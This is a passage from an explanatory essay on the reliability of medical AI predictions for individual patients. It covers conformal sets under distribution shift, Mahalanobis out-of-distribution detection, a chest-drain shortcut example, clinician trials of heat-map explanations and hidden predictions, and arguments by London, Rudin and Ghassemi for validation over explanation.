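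Patients from a new hospital are usually not exchangeable with the earlier ones. In Eniolade's test, the sets contained the correct answer for 80–98% of the Indian patients but only 21–25% of the Boston patients. This drop was hard to detect from the sets themselves. One model gave every Boston patient a single answer, which was correct for 23.7% of them, exactly the share who had kidney disease. The model had therefore probably labelled everyone as ill. Coverage also failed when Mehrtens and colleagues applied a tumour classifier to images from two new centres, but recalibrating it with 1,000 of those images restored the guarantee. An emergency department could also recalibrate its model if it had enough patients with confirmed diagnoses.

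### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to check whether the patient resembles the training patients at all. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance D between the patient's latent representation z and the training data:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the average representation of the training patients, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to differences in directions where the training patients vary little. Researchers often calculate D² separately for each diagnosis and keep the smallest value. They have used the method to detect unfamiliar inputs since 2018, according to *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024).

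Suppose the drain model represents each X-ray by a single number, 1 if it shows a drain and 0 if it doesn't. The formula then reduces to (z − μ)²/σ², where σ² is the variance. Among training patients with healthy lungs, 5% had a drain, so μ is 0.05 and σ² is 0.0475. No patient in the emergency department has a drain, so D² for each of them is 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.05. The average for the healthy training patients is 1, so all the emergency patients, including the 60 who are ill, are close to the centre of the healthy group and none looks unusual.

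The distance works better when the image contains something absent from the training images. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They then tested whether the distance or the network's confidence could identify images with rulers or annotations, and whether either could identify wrong diagnoses. The table gives the AUROC for one of their two networks.

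| Task | Signal | Skin | Breast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect images with the new mark | Confidence | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Detect images with the new mark | Distance | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Detect wrong diagnoses | Confidence | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Detect wrong diagnoses | Distance | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Distance was better than confidence at finding unfamiliar images but worse at finding errors, which neither did well. A ruler in the image sometimes made the network more confident. When Anthony and Kamnitsas digitally removed the marks, some correct diagnoses became wrong, so the network had been right in those cases only because of the mark. Discarding the least confident predictions increased the share of these mark-dependent diagnoses among the marked images that remained. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both signals together, although this means rejecting more predictions.

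Newer distance measures are better at finding unfamiliar images. *MaRS* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis formula to the part of a representation that a reconstruction fails to capture, and it outperformed earlier methods on three types of medical image. But no measure of unfamiliarity would help with the emergency department's X-rays, because each one is a familiar kind of image.

### A feature known to be spurious

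If an audit has already identified a spurious feature, the system could raise an alert whenever that feature is active. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes finding such features by looking for parts of a network that behave differently from the rest. In a melanoma model, one of these parts responded to sticking plasters.

At the training hospital, an alert for the drain feature would mark the 425 patients with drains. In the emergency department it would never go off, because the drain feature is inactive in all 200 patients. The model's estimates are low because there is no drain, and an alert triggered by active features cannot detect that. An alert can also go off needlessly if the feature barely affects the answer, as with the race features in Gemma-2.

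A more informative check is to change the cue and run the model again. If someone digitally adds a drain to an emergency patient's X-ray, the estimated risk rises from 17% to 94%, so this patient's estimate depends on the missing drain. Because nobody in the department has been treated yet, that dependence is a good reason to reject the estimate. Of the signals considered here, this one comes closest to showing that a single prediction is unjustified. However, someone must already suspect the drain to run the check, and the tests described earlier were poor at finding shortcuts that nobody suspected.

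### One patient and two hundred

Most of the signals become more useful when the department looks at all its patients together.

| Signal | One patient | All 200 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability | No warning | 60 are ill, compared with 35 expected |
| Conformal set, 90% target | Both answers | Both answers for everyone |
| Conformal set, 85% target | No warning | Correct for 70%, below the target |
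| Latent distance | No warning | All at the same point, unlike the training patients |
| Active drain feature | No warning | Never active, compared with 42.5% in training |
| Drain added to the image | Risk rises to 94% | Risk rises to 94% for everyone |

Comparing 60 with 35 requires enough confirmed diagnoses. After 20 patients, the department might have seen six collapsed lungs where the model predicted three or four, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in eight.

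The department could notice a problem sooner by looking only at the model's outputs. At the training hospital, the model gave 42.5% of patients a risk of 94%. If the emergency patients were similar, there would be a 0.4% chance that none of the first ten would get that score. The department could run this check without knowing any diagnoses or suspecting anything about drains. But the check can show only that the patients differ from the earlier ones, and someone would still have to find out whether the difference matters.

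### What clinicians do with explanations

A warning helps only if the clinician acts on it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the participants also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray.

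Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the loss from the biased models by about two points, but this effect was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial is therefore consistent with a moderate benefit, but not with one large enough to cancel the harm. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious, with heat maps that highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease. The study was an online survey, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients.

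Trials with other kinds of explanation give mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and to 88.5% when heat maps were added. The further gain with heat maps was not significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

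*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports the most favourable result, from an experiment that tested written explanations from GPT-4 with 101 US radiologists. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors.

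Their other results make that doubtful. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it didn't. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, though this left out cases in which AI advice made the most difference. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the brief format. With a ranked list of possible diagnoses, they followed the wrong first choice 80% of the time.

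Uncertainty scores don't reliably prevent this either. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts who saw such scores still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Experience helps more but doesn't prevent the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

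### Withholding a doubtful prediction

A hospital could instead hide any prediction that a warning signal marks as doubtful. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and a nearly perfect signal. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and hid every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. In place of each hidden prediction, the clinicians saw a message that the model was leaving the decision to them. The table gives the results for the conditions on which the model's prediction was doubtful.

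| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but this comparison was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age and training.

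Even if a signal correctly identified all 200 estimates as worthless, hiding them might lead doctors in the emergency department to miss more collapsed lungs than if the department had never installed the model.

### Does tested reliability suffice?

If neither warnings nor explanations can show whether a prediction is justified for one patient, it is unclear what would entitle a doctor to rely on it. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that tested accuracy is enough. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that theories that seemed to explain a treatment have often turned out to be wrong. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued similarly in 2021 that a result deserves trust if it comes from a process that reliably gives correct results. They hold that validation, robustness tests and a record of past use can establish this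 reliability even if no one understands the algorithm. They add that a result's trustworthiness does not by itself justify acting on it.

On this view, the emergency department's predictions are unjustified because nobody has shown that the model is reliable there. That verdict is right, and reaching it doesn't require knowing about the drain. But it is hard to decide which patients a test of reliability should cover. At the training hospital, the model was right for 87.5% of all patients, yet its AUROC among patients without drains was 0.5 there too. A test could have revealed the fault before the model was used elsewhere, but only if someone had thought to test those patients separately.

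The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly, because an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong in places. An explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself. Rudin also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate. If the chest-drain model were additive, like Caruana's pneumonia model, it would have a term for a drain of +4.3 on the log-odds scale, and anyone who read that term would see that the model could not help with untreated patients.

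But an X-ray model starts from pixels, with no separate variable for drains. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. If the stored examples of a collapsed lung all showed drains, a radiologist could notice. A scanner's noise pattern would be much harder to recognise. Reading the model also wouldn't reveal that 30% of the emergency patients are ill, so the department would still need a test.

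Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned in 2021 that explanations of single cases give false assurance. Because a heat map marks only a location, doctors tend to assume that the model responded to whatever they would have looked for there. Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations can be useful for examining a model's general behaviour, but they recommend thorough validation to protect patients. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) also favours verification over explanation, partly because of Jabbour's 2023 trial.

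The emergency department example supports this warning. Patients there have no drain for a heat map to mark, so any heat would fall on something else, perhaps the lungs, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that the model had examined them. At the training hospital, though, heat on drain after drain would help a developer decide which patients to test separately.

London's position and the warning from Ghassemi and colleagues both depend on validation, but evidence of it is rare. Of the 705 imaging studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, 24.5% had confirmed external validation, and ten (1.4%) reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026), which examined models that combine several kinds of data, estimates that 4.3% of studies combined external validation, calibration and an assessment of whether the model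 would improve decisions. Many of these studies compare technical methods and may never lead to a product. Still, usually nobody has checked whether a model is reliable for patients like the one a doctor is treating.
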